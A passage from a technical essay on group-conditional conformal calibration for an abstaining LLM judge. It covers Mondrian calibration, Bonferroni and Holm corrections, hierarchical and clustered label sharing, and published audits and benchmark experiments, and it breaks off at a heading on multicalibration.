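The simplest way to show this is Mondrian calibration, which calibrates each group separately. It comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that return sets and that includes CS-WCP. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced it in the working paper "Mondrian Confidence Machine". According to the 2020 review *Conformal Prediction*, the name is a tribute to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose separate blocks of colour resemble the method's separate groups.

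A guarantee on the overall error rate still allows large differences between groups. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) describes an example from a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, in which a predictor of handwritten digits had an error rate of almost exactly 5% overall, as intended, but 11.7% on fives and below 1% on zeros.

### Running the search inside each group

For an abstaining judge, the procedure has four steps.

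1. Choose groups that do not overlap, and a rule that assigns every case to one of them before anyone has labelled it. The rule might use a domain tag, the language of the question or the type of task.
2. Sort the calibration cases with that rule.
3. Run the threshold search separately on each group's labels, at the same α and δ, and keep the last threshold that passes.
4. For each new case, look up its group and apply that group's threshold. If no threshold passed for the group, abstain on all of its cases.

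The user has to fix the groups before she looks at the labels. Otherwise she could put all the disagreements in a group called "difficult" and certify the rest. The judge would then look more reliable on the remaining groups than it is, because their high agreement would be partly due to chance.

*Conformal Prediction* notes that each group can have its own error level. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a reason from spam filtering, where losing a real email is worse than letting spam through. A user could set a 5% error target for medical questions and 15% for casual chat. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), each group can even have its own score or calibration method, so a different model could judge the Finnish cases.

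The stopping rule is the same as in the pooled search, and it's easy to get wrong. Salem and colleagues, who calibrate language models group by group, test 100 candidate thresholds and take the loosest one whose Clopper–Pearson bound passes, even if a stricter one failed. This lets a bad threshold through by chance more often than δ allows.

### The theorem and the rank argument

For prediction sets, Vovk's theorem is short. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then for every group g

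P(the set misses the true label | the new case is in group g) ≤ α

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a textbook proof that counts positions in a ranking. Every case has a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output. If a group has 32 calibration cases, adding a new case from the same group makes 33 scores. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 33 positions (ignoring ties). For α = 0.10, the threshold is the 30th smallest calibration score, and the set includes every label that scores no higher than that. The set contains the true label if the new score is among the 30 lowest of the 33, which happens with probability 30/33, or 90.9%.

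In general, with n_g calibration cases in the group, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n_g + 1)⌉

If k is (1 − α)(n_g + 1) rounded up to a whole number, set coverage in the group is k/(n_g + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument doesn't use cases from other groups, so it only requires exchangeability within each group.

In a very small group, k exceeds the number of calibration scores. With eight calibration cases and α = 0.10, for example, k is 9, but there are only eight scores. The textbook rule then sets the threshold to infinity, which preserves the guarantee but makes the set useless, because it contains every possible label.

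The rank argument doesn't apply directly to accepted judgments. It counts errors over all cases in a group, whereas an agreement guarantee counts them over the cases above a threshold, and the labels helped to choose that threshold. The binomial argument for the pooled search does apply. Once the rule has sorted the calibration cases, those in group g are independent draws from that group's own population, and the earlier proof works with "the group" in place of "all cases". If d_g(λ) is the group's true disagreement rate among cases with confidence of at least λ, and λ_g is the threshold at which its search stops, then

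P(d_g(λ_g) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ for every group g

where a group on which the judge always abstains counts as meeting the target.

A conformal predictor's groups may also depend on the true label, as in the digit example, because the predictor tries each possible label in turn and compares it only with calibration cases that have that label. An abstaining judge with one threshold per group can't use a group such as "cases where people preferred the shorter answer", because the group has to be known before the judge gives a verdict.

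### What happens when the mix changes

If every group meets the target, the total does too, whatever the mix. In the earlier example of three groups, doubling the smallest one pushed the total past 10%. Suppose separate calibration instead leaves the two larger groups at 9% and 8%, and abstains on the smallest. The total is then between 8% and 9% for any mix. If the smallest group grows, the judge decides a smaller share of cases, but its verdicts are as reliable as before.

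The user doesn't need to estimate the new proportions, as she would for reweighting, but the judge must behave the same way inside each group. If the coding questions become harder, the certificate for coding no longer applies, and neither does the claim about the total. This is a real risk, as Shihab and Afrin's natural shifts showed. Such a change can also go unnoticed, because each group's certificate is itself an average. A "medical" group could go from mostly English at calibration to mostly French a year later while its share of the traffic stays the same.

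The claim about the total also requires all the groups to meet the target at once, but the theorem for the judge covers each group separately.

### Each group, or all groups at once

Suppose a platform certifies twelve domains separately at δ = 0.10. Any particular domain has at most a 10% chance of a bad threshold. The chance that at least one of the twelve has a bad threshold can be much larger. The groups have no cases in common, so their searches are independent, and if each fails with probability 0.10 then

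P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

On average, 1.2 of the twelve certificates would be wrong.

The guarantee a user needs depends on how they will use it. A hospital that sends the judge only medical questions needs only the medical certificate to hold. A platform that advertises "at least 90% agreement in every domain" needs all twelve certificates to hold at once, as does anyone who relies on the total holding under any mix of domains. They need a *simultaneous* guarantee, in which the probability that any of the twelve certificates fails is at most δ.

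The 72% is a worst case. A group's chance of failing is close to δ only if its search reaches a threshold where the true disagreement rate is barely above α. If the true rate is below α at every threshold on the list, the group can't fail. When a group does fail, its true rate is usually only slightly above α. For α = δ = 0.10, a group needs at least 22 accepted labels to pass at a threshold, and with exactly 22 it can have no disagreements. With 22 accepted labels, a group with a true disagreement rate of 12% would pass in 6% of calibration sets, compared with 0.7% for a group with a rate of 20%.

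The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the failure probability δ equally among the groups, so each of G groups runs its search at δ/G. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any group fails is at most G × δ/G = δ, whether or not the groups are independent. With twelve independent groups and δ = 0.10, the exact calculation allows 0.87% per group instead of 0.83%, which is too small a gain to be worth the trouble. The correction makes each group's test stricter. With these twelve groups and α = 0.10, a group with no disagreements needs 46 accepted labels to pass instead of 22.

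A user can soften this by reducing G before looking at any labels. Salem and colleagues drop every group with fewer than 30 calibration cases and divide the whole of δ among the rest. On one of their benchmarks, which had only five groups to certify, they found that removing the correction barely changed the measured results. That fits the point about worst cases, but without the correction there is no guarantee that holds for all groups at once.

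Holm's procedure, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same simultaneous guarantee and never certifies fewer groups than Bonferroni. It is easiest to follow when each group has one threshold, fixed in advance. For each group, compute the probability of seeing as few disagreements as the calibration set contains if the true rate were exactly α:

p_g = P(Binomial(n_g, α) ≤ k_g)

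where n_g is now the number of accepted calibration cases in the group and k_g the number of disagreements among them. Sort the groups from the smallest p to the largest. Compare the smallest with δ/G, the next with δ/(G − 1), then δ/(G − 2), and so on. Stop at the first group whose p is too large, and certify all the groups before it. Here is an invented example with four groups and α = δ = 0.10.

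| Group | Accepted cases | Disagreements | p | Bonferroni level | Holm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 120 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.025: passes | 0.025: passes |
| Summaries | 52 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.025: fails | 0.033: passes |
| Medical | 80 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.025: fails | 0.050: passes |
| Legal | 30 | 2 | 0.411 | 0.025: fails | 0.100: fails |

Bonferroni certifies one group and Holm certifies three, from the same labels.

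The later tests are easier, but the chance of certifying any group that misses the target is still at most δ. Suppose m of the G groups miss it. Before its first mistake, the procedure has certified only groups that meet the target, and there are G − m of those, so the level is at most δ/m. A first mistake therefore requires one of the m bad groups to have a p-value of at most δ/m. Each does so with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any does is at most δ.

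Holm's idea still works with a full threshold search in each group, but a group's share of δ can go to the other groups only after the group has passed the loosest threshold on its list. The same proof applies, because a group with a bad threshold on its list can't reach the end without passing a bad threshold. It therefore helps to keep the lists short and to end them at a threshold that accepts as many cases as the user needs.

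### The Alzheimer's audit

Mondrian calibration seems to fail badly in some published results. The most striking is in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease, such as protein levels and cognitive test scores, up to four years ahead. Each forecast has a band of plausible values around it. Set coverage here is the share of visits at which the band contains all the measured values.

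The study used two sets of patients, two forecasting models and two targets, 90% and 95%. For each attribute, such as age or genetic risk, it chose one group to check before examining the results, nearly always the group at highest risk. This gave 68 combinations. In 57 of them, at least one of the two standard methods fell more than a percentage point short of the target. That count combines failures of both methods. A single band for everyone fell short in 44% of the combinations, and a Mondrian band for each group fell short in 71%.

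So the Mondrian band, which in theory protects each group, did worse than the single band. Its coverage was lowest for patients with two copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. At the 95% target, it covered 58% of their visits, compared with 96% for the single band.

The theorem rules this out, but Zhong and colleagues didn't use its procedure. At a 95% target, that procedure gives an infinitely wide band for any group with fewer than 19 calibration scores. Such a band wouldn't help a doctor, so for those groups they used the largest score in the group instead. With n scores, a new score is below the largest with probability n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one score, 67% for two and 75% for three.

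The groups were that small. Zhong and colleagues divided the patients into ten folds, calibrated on about 73 patients at a time, and treated each of three follow-up times separately. Patients with two copies of ε4 had 45 visits in total in the smaller cohort. By a rough count, that leaves two or three calibration scores for each band. The confidence interval for the 58% runs from 51% to 78%, about what the formula gives.

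The formula also fits the rest of the data. Across 1,346 groups of all sizes, for one model at the 95% target, measured coverage differed from the predicted value by 0.2 percentage points on average. The audit therefore supports the method's mathematics, but it also shows that people will be tempted to modify the method when its output is useless.

In larger groups, Mondrian calibration raised coverage to the target. In the second cohort, with a 90% target, coverage rose from 87.6% to 91.5% for men (695 visits) and from 85.8% to 90.7% for people with little schooling (226 visits). The single band was too narrow for these groups, and more data would not have fixed this. When Zhong and colleagues gave the single band more calibration data, its coverage for ε4 carriers in the first cohort fell from 88.9% to 86.2%.

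To fix the small groups, they kept the separate bands and reused scores from the other folds, which increased a typical group from about 17 visits to about 78. For patients with severe symptoms, this raised coverage from 72.5% to 95.0% at the 95% target. Their full method also stops any group's band from being narrower than the single band, and its coverage reached 93.3% for patients with two copies of ε4. The formal guarantee is looser when scores are reused, with roughly twice the error rate.

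For an abstaining judge, the infinite band corresponds to abstaining on the whole group, and the shortcut to accepting the group's most confident cases anyway. If a group has five accepted labels and all of them are agreements, the observed disagreement rate is zero, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at δ = 0.10 is 37%. A judge that disagreed with people on 37% of this group's cases would still produce five agreements in a row one time in ten.

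### The survey study

A different complaint is that Mondrian calibration makes groups less equal. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested the method on 4,591 respondents to a survey by the US pollster Pew Research Center. They predicted each person's answer, on a five-point scale, to a question about whether AI's impact will be positive or negative. They defined twelve groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits with a target of 90%.

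They measured fairness by the gap in set coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups in each split. With their strongest model, the gap averaged 13.5 points with a single threshold and 14.7 points with Mondrian calibration. Mondrian calibration also made the sets slightly larger, from an average of 3.24 labels to 3.28. They conclude that group-by-group calibration "is not a dependable fairness remedy" in this setting.

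Averaged over the 100 splits, though, coverage with a single threshold ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across the twelve groups, and four groups were below 90%. With Mondrian calibration it ranged from 89.7% to 93.5%, and the two groups below 90% were short by at most 0.3 points. The group with the lowest coverage under the single threshold, Black respondents with college degrees, went from 86.7% to 92.5%. The theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage in each group on average over calibration sets, and the Mondrian results roughly match that. Small misses are unsurprising because Rafe and Das weight the respondents to represent the US population when they measure coverage, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

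For both methods, most of the gap in a single split is probably noise in the test data. The smallest group has about 32 test cases per split, so chance alone moves its measured coverage by about 5 points in either direction. By a rough calculation, a method with exactly 90% coverage in all twelve groups would still show an average gap of more than 10 points on test sets of this size.

The extra 1.2 points under Mondrian calibration may be partly real, because thresholds from small groups are unstable. Vovk's formula implies that with 32 calibration cases and a 90% target, one calibration set in ten gives a threshold whose true coverage in the group is below about 84%. With 355 cases, the figure is about 88%. Coverage averaged over calibration sets meets the target in both cases, but a user has only one set. Rafe and Das steadied the thresholds by pulling each group's towards the overall one,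 which reduced the gap to 13.3 points, but the theorem no longer applies to thresholds adjusted this way.

If a judge's certificates have a δ, this instability mostly reduces the number of cases it accepts. The Clopper–Pearson bound adds a margin for small samples, so a group with few labels gets a stricter threshold or none. Suppose all 32 calibration cases in a group are above the threshold. At α = δ = 0.10, the group passes only if none of them is a disagreement. A judge that disagrees with people on 5% of the group's cases, half the permitted rate, would pass about one time in five. Otherwise it would have to try a stricter threshold, with even fewer labels, or abstain on the group. Recalibrating could therefore change the judge from deciding most of the group's cases to deciding none.

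A certificate for each group also doesn't make the groups equal. It puts a ceiling on disagreement, and one group can be at 9% while another is at 2%. A user who wants equality has to decide what should be equal, and equal coverage, the obvious choice, can make other outcomes less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomized trials in which people used prediction sets to help with classification tasks. Sets calibrated separately for each group led to more unequal gains in accuracy than sets from a single threshold. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because harder groups need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. A judge that gives one verdict or none has no set size, but its acceptance rate will be lowest for the groups that are hardest for it.

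## Sharing labels between related groups

When a group has too few labels for its own certificate, a related group often has plenty. For example, a user with 400 labels for Swedish summaries and 12 for Danish ones has some reason to expect the judge to do about as well in both languages, and could use the Swedish labels to help set the threshold for Danish.

The Danish cases then get verdicts, but the guarantee covers an average over Danish and the related groups. How well it holds for Danish alone depends on how the method chooses those groups. In one method the user arranges the groups in a tree, and in another an algorithm combines groups with similar scores.

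### A tree of groups

Salem and colleagues' method, hierarchical group-conditional conformal risk control (HG-CRC), arranges groups in a tree. The root contains every case. Below it are domains, each divided into finer groups, such as levels of difficulty. A hard medical question belongs to the "hard medical" node, the "medical" node and the root.

Calibration works from the bottom of the tree to the top.

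1. Drop every node with fewer than 30 calibration cases, and divide δ equally among the remaining nodes (the Bonferroni correction).
2. Search for a threshold at each of the deepest nodes, using that node's labels.
3. Remove the calibration cases that those thresholds accept, since the nodes above will never have to decide cases like them.
4. Move up a level and repeat with the labels that are left, until the root has had its turn.

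A new case follows the same route, starting at its deepest node. If that node has a threshold and the judge's confidence clears it, the judge gives its verdict. Otherwise the case moves to the parent node, where the same check applies. The judge abstains only if its confidence clears no threshold on the path, so a group without its own threshold can still get verdicts through its parent.

The third step matters because the cases a parent decides are a different mix from those in its full set of labels. Suppose the medical node has a child for questions about drugs. At a threshold of 0.85, the judge disagrees with people on 2% of the drug questions it accepts and 16% of the other medical questions it accepts, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is 9%, so with enough labels a search over all medical cases would allow 0.85. But the child node decides the drug questions first, so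 only the other questions reach the medical node, and the judge disagrees with people on 16% of those it accepts.

### Two versions of the method

A child group's threshold depends on its calibration labels, and the threshold determines which cases are left over for the parent group. The search for a threshold tends to stop just before a run of disagreements, so the leftover calibration cases helped determine the threshold. New cases did not, so the leftover labels are no longer a fair sample of the new cases that reach the parent.

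The *split* version of HG-CRC avoids this by giving each level of the tree its own share of the labels. A parent's labels then don't affect its children's thresholds, but in a three-level tree each level gets only a third of the data.

The *in-sample* version, which the main experiments use, reuses every label at every level and pays for it in the theorem. Let ε be the probability that the judge would treat a new case differently if that case had been among the calibration cases. With G nodes, the chance that any node misses its target is then at most

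δ + Gε

Salem and colleagues estimated ε by leaving out one calibration case at a time. It averaged less than 0.5%, which would raise a 5% bound on the failure probability to at most 7.5% in a tree with five nodes. The largest value on their smaller benchmark was 34%, which would raise the bound to 175%, so it would guarantee nothing. Splitting the labels lowered the acceptance rate on that benchmark by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. That is a modest loss in exchange for a proof, although the proof for the split version also treats the chosen threshold as the only one tested.

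### What a group on the tree is promised

Each node's guarantee covers only the verdicts given at that node. If every node meets the target, the overall average does too, but the average for a named group may still fall short.

A group with no threshold of its own gets all its verdicts from higher nodes, where the guarantee is an average over all the cases the child nodes left undecided. As before, if the group accounts for a share w of a node's verdicts, its disagreement rate there can be as high as α/w.

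A group with its own threshold can still miss its disagreement target, because cases that don't meet the threshold go to the parent node. Suppose the target is 10%, and the legal node accepts 100 cases with 8 disagreements between the judge and people. The parent then accepts 400 leftover cases from several groups, with 36 disagreements, or 9%. If 40 of those cases are legal and 12 of the 40 are disagreements, the legal group has 20 disagreements in 140 accepted cases, or 14.3%. That exceeds the target, even though both nodes meet it.

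The parent node can accept a legal case that the legal node rejected only if the parent's threshold is looser. Salem and colleagues choose the loosest candidate threshold that passes at each node, so any looser candidate has already failed on the legal group's own labels. It may have failed only because there were too few labels, or because the judge is bad at those cases, but the tree overrides the evidence either way.

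A user could prevent this by letting a case move up to the parent group only when its own group has no threshold. Groups with a threshold would then keep their full guarantee. The others would still depend on the parent's average, which depends on the mix of cases.

A group can meet the minimum of 30 cases and still have to borrow. With δ = 0.05 and five nodes, each node has a failure probability of 0.01 and needs at least 44 accepted labels to pass at α = 0.10, even with no disagreements. A group with 30 to 43 cases therefore always borrows but still uses a fifth of δ. In the split version with three levels, a group needs roughly 132 labels to have 44 on its own level.

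### What the experiments tested

The models in these experiments answer questions rather than judge answers. Salem and colleagues ran three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC Challenge has 1,172 school science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions in 57 subjects with ten options. The answer key stands in for human labels, so a wrong answer counts as a disagreement. The confidence score is the probability the model gives its chosen option.

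The target was a 10% error rate at δ = 0.05. In each of 500 resamples, a random half of the questions served for calibration and the other half for testing. The table's last column gives the share of resamples in which the measured error rate on accepted test questions exceeded 10%.

| Model on ARC Challenge | Method | Acceptance rate | Error rate | Resamples over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Pooled threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
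| Qwen3-4B | HG-CRC | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pooled threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HG-CRC | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pooled threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HG-CRC | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Acceptance for Qwen3-4B falls from 0.849 to 0.478 because HG-CRC limits error at each difficulty level separately. By subtraction, the model was wrong on about 14% of the extra questions that the pooled threshold accepted. The pooled threshold can accept them and still meet its limit because near-perfect answers to easy questions lower the average error. The Bonferroni correction accounts for about 11 points of the 37-point fall.

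On ARC, the paper's flat baseline, which sets a separate threshold for each domain, gave exactly the same results as the pooled threshold. The paper's copy of ARC has only one domain, "science", so the two methods ran the same calculation on the same labels. This is a simpler explanation than the one Salem and colleagues give, which is that a pooled threshold already suits every group when the mix of cases is stable.

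MMLU-Pro has real domains, but the models were too weak for it. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong and accepted essentially none. Llama accepted 9.1% with a pooled threshold and 2.7% with HG-CRC, and its worst group still exceeded the target by 1.4 points. The paper therefore has no case where the tree worked well on groups that differ by subject.

Low acceptance also makes a low failure rate less reassuring. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) notes that a calibration set counts as a success under δ if the search finds no threshold. If a node has δ = 0.01 and the search finds a threshold in only 2% of calibration sets, up to half of those thresholds could be bad. In Balaji's simulations of an exact-bound rule, at most 0.3% of all calibration sets gave a bad threshold, but in one setting these made up 69% of the few sets that gave any threshold. The median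 excess over the target was small, at 4% to 12% of the target in nearly every setting.

A judge would probably have a lower acceptance rate than these models did, because people's labels are less consistent than an answer key. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels, Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate with a pooled threshold fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. When they flipped 10%, it fell to 8.5%.

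### Difficulty measured by the model's own confidence

ARC has one domain, so the only groups that matter there are three levels of difficulty. Salem and colleagues define these by the model's confidence, calling the third of questions where it is most confident "easy" and the third where it is least confident "hard". The threshold uses the same confidence score, which affects two of their main results.

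The 47% figure for a changed mix comes from calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions and testing on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy. For this score, more hard questions means more questions with low confidence, so the researchers repeated the test with difficulty levels taken from a different model's confidence.

| Resamples over 10% after the mix changed | Pooled, own confidence | Separate, own confidence | Pooled, other model's confidence | Separate, other model's confidence |
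|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The pooled threshold still failed often, so the definition alone doesn't explain the problem. The misses were probably modest, because Qwen3-4B's average error rate in the 47% case was 9.9%, right at the target, so many resamples landed a little above it. The "separate" columns show a plain threshold for each difficulty level, with no tree or correction, so this experiment supports separate calibration but not sharing labels.

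Salem and colleagues also compared the methods at equal acceptance rates. The pooled threshold had left the worst difficulty group over the target in 70% to 96% of resamples. When they tightened it to accept only as many questions as HG-CRC, it protected the groups about as well in five of six settings. They concede that most of HG-CRC's advantage came from accepting fewer questions, but argue that HG-CRC finds a safe acceptance rate by itself, while the tightened threshold had to copy that rate.

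The tree and a single threshold are almost certain to tie on these groups, because the three levels are consecutive ranges of one score. If the tree accepts all the easy questions, part of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, it accepts exactly the questions that a single threshold somewhere in the medium range would. With domains and languages, the same confidence can mean 95% agreement in one group and 75% in another, so a single threshold could not accept the same questions as the tree.

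### Why the pooled threshold missed so often

Even with an unchanged mix, the pooled threshold missed the target in 9% to 11% of resamples, although δ, the allowed failure rate, was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, for which they call the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. But the bound is valid at any sample size, and a loose bound would lower the failure rate by making the search more cautious.

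The search itself is a more likely cause. Suppose a model is wrong just over 10% of the time at every threshold, so that every threshold is bad. At δ = 0.05, a threshold that accepts 46 calibration cases passes if at most one is wrong, which has a 4.8% chance. A looser threshold that accepts those cases and 46 more passes if at most four are wrong, which has a 4.1% chance. The chance that at least one of the two passes is 7.2%. A search that starts at the stricter threshold and stops at the first failure picks a bad threshold at most 4.8% of the time here. A search that takes the loosest passing threshold does so 7.2% of the time with just these two candidates, and HG-CRC tries 100.

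*Learn then Test* (2021), a general framework for this kind of calibration, includes the same search, which stops at the first failure. *I-CALM* (2026), which calibrates when a language model should decline to answer, starts such a search from several thresholds and divides δ among them. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, also uses the looser rule of taking the largest threshold whose bound passes.

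Noise in the test half may also contribute to the recorded misses. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 questions from the whole pool and 89 of them are wrong. Its error rate is 8.9%, which meets the target. If the questions are split into halves of 500, the threshold passes calibration only when the calibration half has at most 38 errors, which happens in about 9% of splits. The test half then has at least 51 errors, or 10.2%, so the experiment records a miss every time the threshold passes.

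Each explanation could produce most of the excess alone, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, also picked the loosest candidate that passed, but divided δ by the number of candidates. In tests on detectors of faulty machines and AI-generated images, using random splits of real data, only 2 of 3,000 runs exceeded the target. A correction that strict also leaves room for test noise, so the result shows that the correction works but not which problem it fixed.

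### Grouping by similar scores

A tree reflects the user's idea of which groups are related, but the judge may not behave similarly on those groups. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the scores to determine which groups are related. It studies prediction sets for images, with the true class as the group. With a single threshold and a 90% coverage target on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the sets contained the true class for 50.8% of water jug images and 99.2% of flamingo images.

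Their method, clustered calibration, uses one part of the labels to form clusters and the rest to set thresholds.

1. For each class, summarize the scores of its true labels by a few quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
2. Put classes with similar quantiles in the same cluster, using the standard k-means algorithm and giving more weight to classes with more labels.
3. Set one threshold per cluster from the remaining labels of all its classes.
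4. Give any class that is too rare to cluster the pooled threshold.

The table shows results on ImageNet with a simple score, one minus the probability the classifier gives a label. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between each class's set coverage and 90%.

| Average labels per class | Pooled: gap | Separate: gap | Clustered: gap | Pooled: set size | Separate: set size | Clustered: set size |
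|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 354.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Clustering helps most at around 20 to 75 labels per class. Ding and colleagues recommend the pooled threshold when there are fewer than 10 labels per class, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100. A better score can provide some of the same benefit. With a score designed to adapt to the difficulty of each image, the pooled threshold had a gap of 2.6 points at 20 labels per class, the same as clustering, although its sets averaged about 26 labels.

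Set coverage averaged over a cluster is provably at least 1 − α, whichever classes the cluster contains. Each class in the cluster is also guaranteed coverage of at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. This distance is the largest difference, over all scores, between the shares of the two classes that fall at or below a given score. If the classes have identical score distributions, ε is zero and each class gets the full 1 − α guarantee. A class that uses the pooled threshold is guaranteed only the average coverage over all classes.

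This differs from HG-CRC, whose theorem has nothing corresponding to ε, so a borrowing group's promise doesn't improve when its relatives really are similar. The idea carries over to an abstaining judge, but the penalty is larger. Suppose that at every threshold a group differs from its cluster by at most ε in two shares: the share of its cases that the judge accepts, and the share that it accepts and gets wrong. If the cluster meets the target and the judge accepts a share a of the group's cases, then the group's disagreement rate d satisfies

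d ≤ α + ε(1 + α)/a

With α = 0.10, ε = 0.05 and half the cases accepted (a = 0.5), the limit is 21%. Dividing by a makes the penalty largest for groups on which the judge mostly abstains.

The formula also requires a value for ε, which a small group has too few labels to estimate well. With 20 labels, the standard 95% confidence band extends about 0.30 on each side of the measured distribution. Narrowing that to 0.05 takes about 740 labels, more than the group would usually need for its own certificate. A claim that two groups are similar enough to share a threshold therefore has to rest partly on outside knowledge, such as how similar Danish and Swedish are.

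This weakens the case for choosing related groups by their scores when labels are very scarce. The 2024 thesis *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* compares score-based clusters with clusters based on a given class hierarchy. It concludes that the score-based clusters are optimal for conformal prediction, while the hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

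### Borrowing from harder and easier groups

The harm from borrowing labels from the wrong groups depends on whether those groups are harder or easier than the group that borrows them. Salem and colleagues tested the safer case by calibrating on MMLU-Pro and adding labels from ARC, which is much easier. The table gives Llama's acceptance rate on ARC.

| ARC labels | Own labels only | Pooled with MMLU-Pro labels |
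|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Borrowing labels from related groups helped up to about 50 labels. By 100, the harder questions made the judge abstain on cases it could have decided. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, no ARC questions met the MMLU-Pro threshold.

Verdicts get worse when a threshold calibrated on easy questions is applied to hard ones. When ARC questions were sorted by another model's confidence, a threshold calibrated on the easy ones gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 23.3% on the hard ones. Random splits can't reveal this risk. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of differing difficulty, calibrated a pooled threshold on three and tested it on the other three. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 27% of trials, but in none when calibration and test cases came from all six groups.

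For a group with no labels, the most cautious kind of borrowing is to calibrate each known group separately and use the strictest of the thresholds. In tests, this reduced misses from 27% of trials to 1%, but it also reduced the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. It still has no formal guarantee, because the new group can be harder than all the known ones.

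## Guarantees over many overlapping groups

A hard coding question in Hindi belongs to a difficulty group, a domain group and a language group. Mondrian calibration puts each case in only one group, and a tree puts it on only one branch. A user who wants a guarantee for every domain, every language and every difficulty level would have to choose one of these ways of grouping or calibrate every combination separately.

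Certifying every combination of groups takes far more labels than certifying each group. A platform with 12 domains, 8 languages, 3 difficulty levels and 4 task types has 27 groups but 1,152 combinations. If 5,000 calibration labels fall evenly across them, each language has 625 labels and each combination has four or five. Certifying one combination at α = δ = 0.10 takes at least 22 accepted labels, so certifying all of them would take more than 25,000, even if the judge accepted every case and never disagreed with people. K overlapping groups can split the cases into as many as 2^K cells, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026).

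### Why the strictest threshold does not work

One shortcut is to calibrate each group separately and give each case the strictest threshold among its groups. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed this for prediction sets in 2020. It is safe there, because the strictest choice gives the largest set, and a larger set can't miss a label that a smaller one contains. But the sets are often larger than they need to be. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, tested the rule on simulated data and on census incomes, and its coverage was well above the 90% target in some groups. (Christopher Jung, the first author, is not the Jung of *Trust or Escalate*.)

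For an abstaining judge, applying the strictest threshold among a case's groups isn't safe. Suppose the Hindi group's own threshold accepts 100 calibration cases with 9 disagreements, a rate of 9%. Forty of those cases are coding questions, and the judge agrees with people on all of them. The judge does badly on coding questions in other languages, so the coding group's threshold is much stricter, and none of the 40 clears it. The judge then accepts only 60 Hindi cases, still with 9 disagreements, and the rate rises to 15%. A stricter threshold can remove agreements as well as disagreements, so a group's certificate at its own threshold doesn't cover the cases that remain after another group's threshold is applied.

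A single threshold that every group must pass does work. The user goes down a fixed list of thresholds, as in the pooled search, and at each one runs a Clopper–Pearson test at level δ/27 on the accepted cases in each of the 27 groups. She stops at the first threshold where any group fails. The Bonferroni correction allows overlapping groups, so with probability at least 1 − δ every group meets the target at once. A hard Hindi coding question counts towards each of its groups, so 5,000 labels can serve all 27. Testing at δ/27 instead of δ raises the minimum number of accepted labels per group from 22 to 54.

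The drawback is that the shared threshold has to be high enough for the weakest group. If a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to 95% agreement in English but 80% in Hindi, the threshold has to rise until Hindi passes, and the judge abstains on many English cases it would have got right. One fix is to correct the score so that 0.95 corresponds to the same agreement rate in every group.

### Multicalibration

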